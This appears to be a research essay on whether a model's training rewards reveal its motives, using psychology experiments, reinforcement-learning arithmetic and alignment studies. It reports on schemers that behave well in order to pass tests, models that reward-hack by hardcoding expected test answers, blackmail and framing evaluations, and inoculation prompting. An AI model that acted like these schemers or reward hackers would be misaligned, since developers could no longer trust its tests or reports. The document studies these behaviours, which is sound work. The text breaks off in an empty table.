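The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues approached the question by testing what people's motives depend on now. In an experiment published in 1981, 44 women students watched what they took to be live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks as she did a task. Elaine was acting, and the video was a recording. She looked clearly uncomfortable and said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place.

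The experimenters told some students that they could leave if they refused, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials. They also varied empathy by showing each student a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, with values and interests either very like or very unlike the student's own. If empathy makes people help only because they want to end their own distress at the sight of Elaine, they should help less when they can end it by leaving. If they want Elaine to be spared, leaving is no use to them. The percentages who agreed to take her place were:

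| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the student | 91% | 82% |

Students who had little in common with Elaine mostly left when they could. Those who resembled her usually helped whether or not they could leave. Their rates of helping in the two cases, 91% and 82%, differ by one person, since each group had only 11 students. The design resembles the case of Bob, who would not have burned down his garage if the insurance money had been coming anyway. The experimenters offered students a way to relieve their distress without helping, and the empathic students still helped.

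Egoists have a good answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the example of leaving your own mother in grave distress. You would expect to keep thinking about her after you walked away. Perhaps the empathic students expected to keep thinking about Elaine, in which case helping was the only way to feel better even when they were free to go. Like altruism, this kind of egoism predicts high rates of helping in both conditions, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the experiment gives us little reason to prefer altruism.

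In 2009 Stocks and colleagues tested this explanation by varying how easy people thought it would be to put the other person out of their mind. People who felt more empathy still helped more, even when they expected this to be fairly easy. That is good evidence against the explanation, but egoists have others, such as that people might help to avoid being judged. In another of Batson's studies, though, students who felt more empathy offered a lonely student more of their time even when nobody would know if they refused.

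Some of these explanations may not be egoistic. May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, points out that a desire can be partly about the person who has it and still be for someone else's benefit. A man who sees a stranger trapped under a car may want to be the one who saves her, without wanting to gain anything from it. Sober and Wilson had defended a supposedly egoistic explanation of Batson's results, which May argues is incompatible with egoism once we allow for such desires.

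When Batson's group told people that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", even those who felt a lot of empathy helped less if they could leave. This doesn't show that they wanted to help only as a means, because they could have wanted the other person spared for her own sake, but not enough to accept that much pain.

Batson could be right about his subjects' motives even if Sober and Wilson are wrong about where such motives come from. Stich observes that all of Batson's subjects were American, and nearly all were college students. The philosopher Chandra Sripada has proposed that evolution gave us a mechanism for acquiring final desires to follow the norms around us. If so, people who grow up where the norms require helping strangers may come to want to help them for its own sake, while people elsewhere do not. The desire to help strangers would then come from local culture,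 through an evolved mechanism for picking up norms.

### Cloth and wire mothers

Inferences from reinforcement can fail as well. In the 1950s many psychologists thought that infants come to love their mothers because their mothers feed them. A nursing infant experiences its mother and food together thousands of times, so the theory seemed to follow from accepted views about learning. Harry Harlow tested it on rhesus monkeys and reported the results in *The Nature of Love* (1958).

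Harlow separated eight newborn monkeys from their mothers and gave each two artificial ones. One was bare wire mesh, and the other was a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth. Both were warm. Four of the monkeys got milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire mother. Within a few weeks, both groups were spending around 15 hours a day on the cloth mother and at most an hour or two on the wire one. If feeding produces attachment, the monkeys fed by the wire mother should have become attached to her. Instead, they responded to her less as they got older, although she had by then fed them many more times.

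The theory that infants become attached to whatever feeds them had seemed well supported, but a real mother both feeds and holds her infant, so no number of ordinary feedings could distinguish it from the theory that infants become attached to whatever is soft to hold. Harlow's wire mother separated the two theories, much as the odd problem in the earlier example separated wanting passes from wanting reward. Harlow also pointed out that things which acquire value through food tend to lose it fairly quickly when the food stops, as the tone did in temporal-difference learning, whereas attachment to a mother can last for life.

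The experiment shows how an inference from reinforcement can go wrong when it overlooks something the learner already wants. The monkeys were apparently born liking soft contact, and no record of their feedings would have revealed this. The experiment does not show that they wanted the cloth mother for her own sake, since they may have gone to her as a means to comfort.

### What to find out about a history

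For the coding model, the number of rewards matters much less than the range of problems. We need to know whether training included problems where passing the tests, getting reward and writing working software required different behavior, and whether the model could tell when they did. If a test wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year and the model doesn't notice, the result is little evidence of what the model wants, because it would probably write the correct rule and fail the test no matter what it wanted.

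It would also help to know how much of a disadvantage extra reasoning was in training. A model that wants to pass only as a means to reward has to connect the two, at least when its circumstances change. Needing this step could put it at a disadvantage to a model that simply wanted to pass, if developers penalised long answers or if it often misjudged what the grader rewarded. But the step might take only a few words, or the model might store its conclusion, and the disadvantage could then be too small to matter. A 1% advantage made a large difference to the imaginary parents because it lasted for 500 generations. Over 10 generations it would have changed the ratio by only about 10%.

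Finally, we need to know which motives were available. Selection cannot favour a motive that never appears, however useful it would have been, so if the model never wanted reward, the rewards cannot have strengthened that desire. In the case of evolution, it is very hard to check which motives appeared. Stich's parent with the fixed belief may have been common among our ancestors or may never have existed, and we have no early humans to examine. Developers can check more easily, because they can save copies of a model as they train it and see what the earlier ones did.

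## What does reward for task success tell us about a trained model's motives?

Developers can record every reward a coding model receives in training. On the historical definition, that record would largely settle which ends the model's motives are means to. How much developers can learn from it depends on how a reward changes the model and which motives could have produced the rewarded behavior.

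### Reward as an update and reward as a goal

Suppose a model can respond to a programming problem in three ways. It writes a tidy program that passes the tests with probability 0.2, a clumsy one that passes with probability 0.1, and one that fails with probability 0.7. Each response has a score inside the model, and raising the score makes the response more likely. In the simple policy-gradient rule that Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explains, a step of training changes the score of response *i*, on average, by

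α × *p*ᵢ × (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*).

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of the response, *R*ᵢ is its reward, *R̄* is the model's current average reward and α is the learning rate. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average is 0.3. With a learning rate of 1, the tidy program's score rises by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, the clumsy one's rises by 0.07 and the failing one's falls by 0.21, so both ways of passing become more likely.

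The reward is just a number in this calculation. The model need not know that the number exists, let alone want it to be high. The AI researcher Alex Turner made this point influential in 2022, when some people thought that a system trained by reinforcement learning would, by definition, try to maximise its reward. Training strengthens whatever in the model produced the rewarded program. If the model got a leap-year rule right because it was thinking about calendars, the reward strengthens its tendency to think about calendars.

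But a model could also come to want reward this way. If it wrote the program while thinking about how the grader would score it, the reward strengthens that kind of thinking instead. Language models have already read about reward before reinforcement begins, so they can have such thoughts from the start. *Physics of RL*, a March 2026 post about when training favours such thoughts, notes that researchers have already seen models develop unintended reasoning about reward during training.

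*When is reward ever the optimization target* raises another objection to Turner, based on meta-learning, in which training produces a network that itself learns. Suppose a model can see the scores of its earlier attempts at a task, and training favours models that use these scores to improve. The model may come to treat a high score as something to aim for, even though the training algorithm used reward only to adjust weights. So the update rule doesn't determine whether reward becomes the model's goal.

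### Three kinds of motive that earn the same reward

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris try to work out which motives training would favour. They draw a causal diagram for a coding model whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a second network. In the diagram, the model's actions affect the tests passed and the score, and these affect the reward. The reward affects which motives influence what the model does after release, and so what the released model brings about. They call a motive "fit" to the extent that acting on it in training causes it to have influence later.

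We can often judge a motive's fitness from where its object lies on the diagram, but the same motive can be fit or unfit depending on what the model can do. Suppose a model wants the reward recorded in the log files to be high. Editing the log wouldn't increase its fitness, because the log doesn't affect training. But if the model can't edit the log, its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the logged reward and the real one.

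Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motive that are as fit as possible on their diagram. One belongs to the *fitness-seeker*, which wants reward, or something very close to being selected, for its own sake. *Fitness-Seekers*, a later post from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Mallen works, shows how much fitness-seekers can vary. Suppose a model could earn a reward of 1 now or 1.5 one step later, and the training algorithm counts a reward one step away at half its value. A model that wants as much reward as possible over the whole task will wait, but one that wants whatever reinforces its present action most will take the 1, because the later reward counts for only 0.75. If training gives a single reward at the end of each task, as is standard for language models, the two models behave identically.

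Another fitness-seeker might want to keep its influence over the model's behaviour, regardless of reward. Developers could tell this apart from wanting reward by honestly offering the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wanted reward would accept, while one that wanted influence would refuse, because it would expect the developers to retrain it if it accepted.

A *schemer* wants something, such as long-term power or an arbitrary goal like making paperclips, that it is more likely to get later if it is selected. It wants reward only as a means to being selected, and wants to be selected only as a means to that later end. The third kind, called a *kludge*, is a patchwork of narrower motives that together earn full reward. A model might want tests passed, want its explanations to please the second network, and have a habit of writing in whatever answer will pass a faulty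 test. None of these motives has to depend on wanting reward.

In this report's terms, the fitness-seeker has a final motive for reward or selection, the schemer has an instrumental one, and the patchwork has several final motives, perhaps mixed with habits. The historical definition fits the schemer especially badly. If training favoured the desire for paperclips because it led the model to earn reward, the definition counts paperclips as a means to reward, even though the schemer seeks reward in order to get paperclips.

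The motives developers intend are usually a little less fit. A model that wants working software writes the correct leap-year rule and loses the reward when the test is wrong. It could still earn nearly full reward if it also had a few bad habits that guided its behavior when a test was faulty. Developers can also narrow the gap in reward with "inoculation prompting", changing the training instructions to match what the grader rewards. If the instructions tell the model to satisfy the tests even when they are wrong, a model that follows instructions no longer loses reward.

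### Which of the three is most likely?

If a model would have earned the same rewards with any of the three kinds of motive, then by the odds rule those rewards don't change our relative confidence in them. We then have to rely on other considerations, which Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors.

| Consideration | What it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Fitness-seeking or scheming | One goal covers every task |
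| Speed | A patchwork, then fitness-seeking | Less reasoning comes before each action |
| Number of possible goals | Scheming | Almost any long-term goal gives a reason to get selected |
| Pretraining | Motives already prominent in the model | Reinforcement starts from them |

These considerations conflict, and I don't think any of them is strong. For example, the number of possible goals that lead to scheming is weak evidence, because there is little reason to think all goals are equally likely. If there were 99 such long-term goals and one goal of getting reward, the chance of a schemer would be 99% if each were equally likely. But if the model has often thought about reward and hardly ever about 98 of the other goals, the count is little help in predicting which goal training will strengthen.

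How simple a schemer is depends on whether we count only its goal or also the reasoning that connects the goal to its behavior. "Make paperclips" is a simple goal, but a schemer also needs to represent how passing today's tests will lead to paperclips years from now. This extra reasoning takes time, which counts against the schemer, but it could store the conclusion "get reward for now" and act on that quickly, as a self-interested parent could store the conclusion that helping her children benefits her.

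Pretraining gives a model many motives that resemble human ones, and developers may make the intended motives prominent by describing them. More reinforcement can eventually outweigh that prominence if the intended motives lead to less reward than others. But a preference for simpler or faster thinking may persist, since it can matter however long training lasts.

The variety of the training tasks may matter as well. A model could learn a separate trick for each kind of task, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and use that approach for all of them. *Physics of RL* describes a mathematical model in which every response either includes reasoning about reward or does not. When such reasoning gives an initial advantage and transfers well between tasks, training on more varied tasks makes it more likely to become dominant, even if it was rare at the start.

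This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the result depends on some unrealistic assumptions. For example, the mathematical model assumes that when an AI gets better at a task without thinking about reward, it gets no better at doing the task while thinking about reward. One reader objected that working out what the grader wants may be useless without the skill to provide it, in which case training might just improve the skill. Another pointed out that arithmetic is also useful on many tasks but isn't reward-seeking. Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't help us tell a fitness-seeker from a schemer, because *Physics of RL* counts reasoning about reward as reward-seeking whether the model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

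Current models behave in ways that fit these hypotheses. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that they routinely write expected test answers into their programs, train on test data and play down problems to score well. It describes this behaviour as increasingly like fitness-seeking but still somewhat incoherent. A patchwork of bad habits would explain the incoherence more easily than a single strong desire for reward. But all three kinds of motive could lead a model to write in the expected answers, so we can't identify a model's motive from examples of cheating alone.

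### Motives that training cannot separate

When two motives earn the same reward, the update rule can still increase the relative probability of the one that was already more likely. If the probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 in the earlier model now describe its motives, it acts from a desire for working software with probability 0.2, a desire for reward with probability 0.1, and some ineffective motive with probability 0.7. Either of the first two motives leads it to pass. After one step of training, their scores have risen by 0.14 and 0.07, so the first has gone from exactly twice as likely as the second to about 2.15 times as likely.

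The gap keeps growing because the more common motive gets more of the reinforcement. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved that under this rule, when two patterns both earn the maximum reward, the ratio between them always shifts further towards the one that started ahead. They also proved that patterns earning less than the maximum eventually disappear. Gradual training can turn a small initial majority into near-total dominance without ever rewarding one motive more than the other, whereas in the earlier example of 400 models, keeping only the successful ones left the proportions unchanged.

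In Geodesic's simulations, a developer would see the model improve at exactly the same rate whether the good or the bad motive started out stronger. The difference appears only when the model meets a new kind of situation. If the two start equally strong, chance can decide which wins, because whichever happens to produce the first few successes gets stronger and so produces more of the later ones. To find out which motive won, a developer would therefore learn more from examining the model just before reinforcement than from studying its rewards. The proof assumes a fixed set of separate patterns, though, and a real network may blend or alter its motives as it learns. Barzdukas and colleagues did find that training selected among patterns in small language models, but they had built those models to contain the patterns.

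Training also can't reward behaviour that the model never tries, whether that behaviour is cheating or good conduct. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a case in which the models never tried the safe or best course of action, and various changes to the training method, including different prompts, did not reliably fix this.

Behaviour that is merely rare can also stay rare for a long time. Geodesic considers a model whose honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, for an average reward of 0.8, and whose cheating always succeeds, for a reward of 1. Suppose the model initially makes honest attempts 30% of the time, cheats 1% of the time and otherwise makes no useful attempt. Its average reward is 0.25. With a learning rate of 1, the score for each behaviour changes by its frequency times the difference between its reward and that average. The score for honest attempts therefore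 rises by 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165 at first, and the score for cheating by only 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075, even though cheating earns more reward.

This lasts only until the model cheats more than four times as often as it fails to make a useful attempt. Its average reward is then above 0.8, so honest attempts score below average and training starts to discourage them. With the same reward and starting point, developers might get an honest model if they stop early and one that cheats if they continue. They therefore can't conclude from a model's honesty that their reward favoured honesty.

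The order of training matters as well. A model that gets caught cheating a few times early on may stop trying, and so never discover a subtler way of cheating that would have worked. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports that, in simple mazes, preferences learned in one stage of training often survived the next, and reversing the stages could change what an agent ended up preferring. Two models could therefore be rewarded for the same tasks and have different motives, so we need to know when a model was trained on each task as well as what the tasks were.

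### What the rewards leave out

Besides giving reward, developers select models by testing them before release, and if they don't like the results, they change the training and try again. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are 100 candidate models, of which 60 want reward, 30 want what the developers intended and 10 are schemers. An honest offer of reward for bad behaviour exposes 54 of the reward-seekers. The schemers want to be released, so they behave well and pass. Of the 46 models that remain, 30 have the intended motives, so their share has risen from 30% to about 65%. But the schemers' share has also risen, from 10% to about 22%. The test was clearly worth running, and someone who knew only about the rewards wouldn't know that it had changed which motives were likely.

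Developers usually retrain a model rather than throw it away. If they train too directly against the test that revealed a motive, the model may learn to recognise tests instead of losing the motive. Mallen and Shlegeris think something like this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025.

Training can also change what a model believes, which may look like a change in what it wants. Suppose a model wants to do what its developers want, and it writes the correct leap-year rule even though a faulty test treats 1900 as a leap year. It gets no reward. After more problems of this kind, it starts writing code that returns whatever answer the test expects. Training may have made it want to pass tests, or it may still want to do what the developers want and have come to believe, wrongly, that this is what they want.

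These two explanations predict different behavior if the developers convince the model that they would rather have correct programs. A model whose belief had changed would go back to writing the correct rule, but a model whose motive had changed would not. On the present-structure view, the motive to pass is instrumental in the first case and may be final in the second, even though the rewards are the same in both.

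This sort of confusion is especially likely because, as Marklund and colleagues point out, people's beliefs about how to achieve their goals often distort the rewards they choose. A developer might reward programs for containing many comments because she believes comments make software easier to maintain. The model might come to want comments for their own sake, or it might come to share her belief and want them as a means to maintainable software. If the belief is false, only a model that wants comments as a means would have a reason to stop wanting them when it learns this.

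A means can also become an end during training. A schemer might at first want reward only because it wants paperclips. If seeking reward is always its best option in training, it never needs the part of its reasoning that would make it stop if reward no longer helped it make paperclips. Redwood Research suggests that this unused part might gradually disappear, leaving a model that simply wants reward, much like Mill's miser, who began by wanting money for what it could buy.

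This seems possible, but lack of use doesn't by itself remove anything from a network. If the extra reasoning never affects the model's behaviour, reward doesn't select for or against it, so something else has to weaken it, such as a penalty for long answers, a training method that shrinks unneeded weights, or later learning that happens to overwrite it. If the schemer occasionally loses reward by taking a risk to get more paperclips, the reasoning does affect behaviour, and training can select against it directly. We would want to know which of these had happened before concluding that an instrumental motive had become final.

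Finally, a model's motives can change after training ends, even if its weights are fixed. Many systems let a model write notes that it or other copies will read later. If one copy starts pursuing an ambitious goal and writes it into a shared memory, other copies may adopt it. Redwood Research compares this to a period when Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, often called itself "MechaHitler", as a trait that began by accident spread through posts by people and by Grok itself. Reflection could also change a model's motives. A model that wants reward might notice after release that nobody is giving it any, consider what to do instead, and reach a conclusion that nothing in training had favoured.

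### "Just a next-token predictor"

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and some people conclude that this is all the model ever does. If they were right, it would seem odd to ask whether the model wants working software. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) gives two replies.

Their first reply is that functions can change. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds to make it better for play. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company has left the basic product much the same, so on their account its function is still only to displace water. Language models are more like Play-Doh, because developers train them further to answer questions and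 give advice.

I agree that further training gives models new functions, but that doesn't settle whether they have motives. A function is what something is for, and a thing can have one without wanting anything, as Play-Doh does. The reply also doesn't answer the argument for a model that has had no further training. A better reply for such a model is that we can't tell *how* it predicts text from the fact that it was trained to do so. For example, predicting the next move a chess player will write down might require working out a good move.

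Their second reply is closer to this. They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the first knows about pitchers but not about whisking eggs. To explain that, we have to describe what each has learned about how words and sentences fit together. They compare the "just a predictor" view to the view that evolution is only a competition between genes, which misses how genes work together in a whole organism. The comparison supports studying a model's present organisation as well as the process that built it.

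*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used the task language models are trained on to predict what they would get wrong. The approach comes from cognitive science, where researchers often try to understand a mind by asking what problems it developed to solve. It also works for animals. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year, so we would expect them to have better spatial memories than related birds that store fewer, and they do. Language models are trained to predict text from the internet, so the paper predicted that they would do worse when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter.

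In one task, GPT-4 had to decode a message in which each letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. It got 51% right when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, its accuracy fell from 97% for likely answers to 53% for unlikely ones. GPT-4 also did worse on rare versions of a task. When asked to decode a message with a shift of 12 places, which is far less common on the internet than a shift of 13, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

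A model that is unsure how to decode a word tends to choose words that are common in text, much as a person on a bad phone line hears the word she expects. This makes the model more accurate when the answer is likely and less accurate otherwise.

Later training weakened the pattern without removing it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The model decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely ones. It did almost equally well on the common and rare versions of most tasks, at least when the tasks were easy. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second kind. The researchers concluded that to understand a system from its training,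 we have to consider every kind of training it has had.

GPT-4 and o1 are old models now, and we can't infer much from their scores about what current models can do. But the research is still a good example of how to use a model's training history as evidence. The researchers derived a prediction from the training task, and it could have been false. They claimed only that some tasks would be harder than others, not that any would be impossible.

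But the errors don't show that GPT-4 wanted to produce likely text. McCoy and colleagues mention that people get back pain partly because we evolved from animals that walked on four legs. That ancestry helps explain the pain, but it doesn't imply that people want to walk on four legs. An inclination towards likely words may similarly limit how well a model can do what it is trying to do. If so, we would expect a model that knew about the problem to check unlikely answers more carefully, whereas a model that wanted likely text would have no reason to.

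### The analogy with evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that advanced AI would probably end up with goals its developers didn't intend, and they often compare training to evolution. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the comparison in two steps. First, desires are useful. People who kept trying to get a hot meal or a sharper axe did better than people who sat idle, so we evolved desires that we pursue persistently. An AI that can solve very hard problems will probably need similar persistence. Second, a useful desire doesn't have to be for the thing that selection favours. As Papineau also observed, we evolved separate desires for things like hot meals instead of a single desire for descendants. These desires worked well enough at producing descendants until people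 became clever enough to invent birth control.

The analogy is a very good objection to the view that a process which selects for something must produce agents that want it. Turner used it to argue that selecting models for reward need not give us models that want reward. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to stress that the resulting motives may be bad for us, which is compatible with Turner's point.

It is much harder to use evolution to predict which motives a model *will* have. Evolution and reward-based training are mathematically similar. Grzankowski and colleagues explain that we can treat the strength of each response in a simple learner as the share of a population that behaves in that way. Reward then plays the role of reproductive success, and responses that earn more reward become more common. But the equations describe how the shares change, not what the responses are or what motives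 lie behind them. They could apply to schemers replacing less capable models or to well-meaning models doing so.

Training also differs from evolution in important ways. Our distant ancestors could not have wanted to spread their genes, because they didn't know that genes existed. Language models have read a lot about reward, so ignorance doesn't prevent them from wanting what they were selected for. This makes the analogy with evolution a weaker reason to doubt that models will want reward, which isn't necessarily good. Developers can also examine a model, change its training and start again, whereas evolution involved no foresight or judgment of the results. How reassuring this is depends on whether the developers' tests can find the motives that matter.

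Human culture also complicates the analogy. Many people want children, and how many they want depends a great deal on what they have learned from others and what else they care about. Their use of birth control therefore can't be explained simply by evolution having given them a desire for sex instead of a desire for children. Some human motives come from a long process of teaching, argument and reflection that biological selection made possible but did not direct. Mallen and Shlegeris think that AI systems that could build on their own reasoning in this way might also end up with preferences that have little to do with what training selected. If they are right, birth control illustrates how far motives can change after selection, but is a poor example of training alone giving a model the wrong goal.

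## Does the same reward always produce the same motive?

If the reward for a task determined what a model came to want, two models that earned the same reward should end up with the same motives. Researchers have tested this by holding the reward fixed and changing something else, such as the levels of a game or the instructions a model reads while it cheats on a coding test. The models often behave very differently afterwards, but it is harder to tell what explains the difference. They may want different things for their own sake, they may want the same things but have different beliefs about how to get them, or they may only have habits that carry over differently to new situations.

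### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) first reported the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin it had been rewarded for reaching. In training, the agent started at the left of each level and had to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching the coin ended the level and earned a reward of 10, the only reward available. The agent trained on 100,000 levels with different layouts, so it could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent mostly ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently.

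An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and found that their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels. That sounds respectable, but a crude program that did nothing except move and jump to the right got it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. (Their paper promotes a company's own remedy, but these two rates don't depend on the remedy.)

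Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin wherever it was, and doing it more often helped further. The rule for giving reward stayed the same. In the other 98% of levels, running to the right still earned full reward, so those levels could not separate the two motives. The rare levels mattered for the same reason as the occasional coding problem that rewarded the shortest program: an agent with the wrong motive would sometimes lose reward there.

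How much variety an agent needs in training seems to depend on the game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each CoinRun level was enough to make an agent find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

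The historical definition gets the original CoinRun agent wrong. Training strengthened running right because it led to the coin, so the definition counts running right as a means to the coin. But the agent runs right even when that leads away from the coin.

To find out whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end or just going right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the trained network also had a critic, a part that predicts future reward and is used to train the part that chooses moves. The critic's predictions were highest when the agent was next to the wall, whether or not a coin was there. So the same rewards had produced a high value for the wall in the critic and a tendency to run past the wall in the part that chooses moves.

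CoinRun is therefore very good evidence that the same reward rule can lead to different behaviour in new situations, but weaker evidence that it can lead to a different final motive. The agent's skill at getting round obstacles rules out a fixed sequence of moves, but a rule such as "go right, and jump if something is in the way" might explain most of what it did. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test that compares how probable an agent's path is if it is pursuing some goal with how probable it is if it is following a simple rule. They applied the test only to made-up paths on a small grid, because the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games.

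### Collecting too many keys

Another of their games bears more directly on means and ends. The agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys earned nothing by themselves. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The experimenters then switched to twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

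If the agent had wanted keys only to open chests, and had understood that it had enough, it would have stopped collecting them. This looks like Mill's miser, with keys in place of money. But the agent had never seen a surplus of keys, so it may have been acting on something like a belief that more keys always lead to more open chests. Its interest in keys would then still be instrumental, and a few games with spare keys might correct the belief. Trying to collect the pictures suggests a cruder attraction to anything that looks like a key, though that could also be a habit. The experiment shows that the agent collected keys it didn't need, which is not quite enough to show that it did so independently of wanting the chests open.

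Even the full list of training tasks may not determine what an agent pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze. They found that an agent's preference could change when they repeated the training and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a training run.

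They attribute the agents' choices to an arbitrary habit of detecting the goal through one colour channel of the image. We can't tell from the choices alone whether agents with different seeds wanted different objects, or all wanted "the goal" and had learned different ways to recognise it. In the second case, they would be like two people looking for their friend Anna, one by her red coat and the other by her walk.

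### Telling a model that it may cheat

Language models can generalise from one kind of bad behaviour to many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which models that learned to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Inoculation prompting is meant to prevent this. Developers request or permit the bad behaviour during training, then leave out that instruction afterwards.

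In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to imitate maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. When they used the same answers but added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training problems, then removed that instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often in capitals.

They then trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." When tested without the instruction, the models almost never gave the broadly malicious answers that ordinary training on insecure code produces, but they still wrote insecure code. An instruction saying that the model's code often had subtle errors also worked, but a very similar one that left out the part about errors did not.

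In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programs that passed the one visible test by returning its expected answer. When the training problems asked for programs that would work only on that test, the model later cheated less and wrote more correct programs than a model trained on the same examples without that request. With two of the four such instructions they tried, it even solved more problems than before training, though every program it had trained on was a cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in a certain programming language, were much less effective.

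In these experiments the models imitated examples and received no reward. The closest test of reward is in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), which gave Llama 3.3 70B 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that the model had to cheat to pass. It could write the expected answers into the program or make the program exit before the tests ran. Getting reward by cheating is called "reward hacking", and in some training runs the instructions added, "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The grader rewarded the same cheating with or without that sentence.

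Jose and Stastny then gave the models chances to blackmail someone to prevent monitoring, or to frame a colleague, and had another AI look for other kinds of misconduct. They combined the results into one score, which was higher for worse behaviour. Across five runs, models that had learned to cheat without the extra instruction scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that had learned to cheat with it scored about as low as models that had never learned to cheat.

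Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a similar result in 2025, using Anthropic's training tasks. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in that study, and Anthropic began using it to train Claude. But the result may depend on the model or the tasks. Jose and Stastny mention that a replication by the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit.

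These experiments are strong evidence that rewarded behaviour alone does not determine a motive. Training rewarded both of Jose and Stastny's groups of models for cheating on tests, so on the historical definition cheating is a means to reward in both. Yet the two groups behave very differently when given a chance to blackmail someone. The rewarded behaviour may not have been exactly the same, since models in reinforcement learning write their own programs and an instruction can change what they write. But in the imitation experiments the examples were identical, and the instruction still made a large difference.

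The experiments measure only how behaviour generalises, but a difference in means-end structure would explain the results well. A model with permission to cheat can cheat as a way of doing what its developers ask, so it can learn to cheat without learning to ignore them. Without permission, the reward may strengthen whatever leads the model to disregard what they want. Both models could have started with the same final motives, and we can't tell from their scores whether those motives had changed by the end.

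### When the instruction comes back

Dubiński and colleagues found that after inoculation, an instruction that means the opposite of the one used in training sometimes brings the bad behaviour back. This should not happen if inoculation works only by making cheating innocent. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers that matched details of Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. After ordinary training, it called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used a format from the 90 examples. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." With no instruction at test time, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. The rate was also substantial with "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even with "Never adopt any unexpected characters."

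The models seem to have learned a cue made up partly of the instruction's words themselves. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which used an invented word as the cue, reports that negating the instruction or replacing the invented word with English synonyms often still brought out the bad behaviour, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. A person who understood the original instruction as permission would not take its opposite as permission. The cue may also involve more than wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a new prompt brings back more of the behaviour when it puts the network into a state closer to the one the training instruction produced. This similarity predicts the effect better than similarity of text does.

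The details of training also matter. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an instruction that asked for wrong answers, then tested them on unrelated questions with the same instruction.

| Model | What it learned from | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
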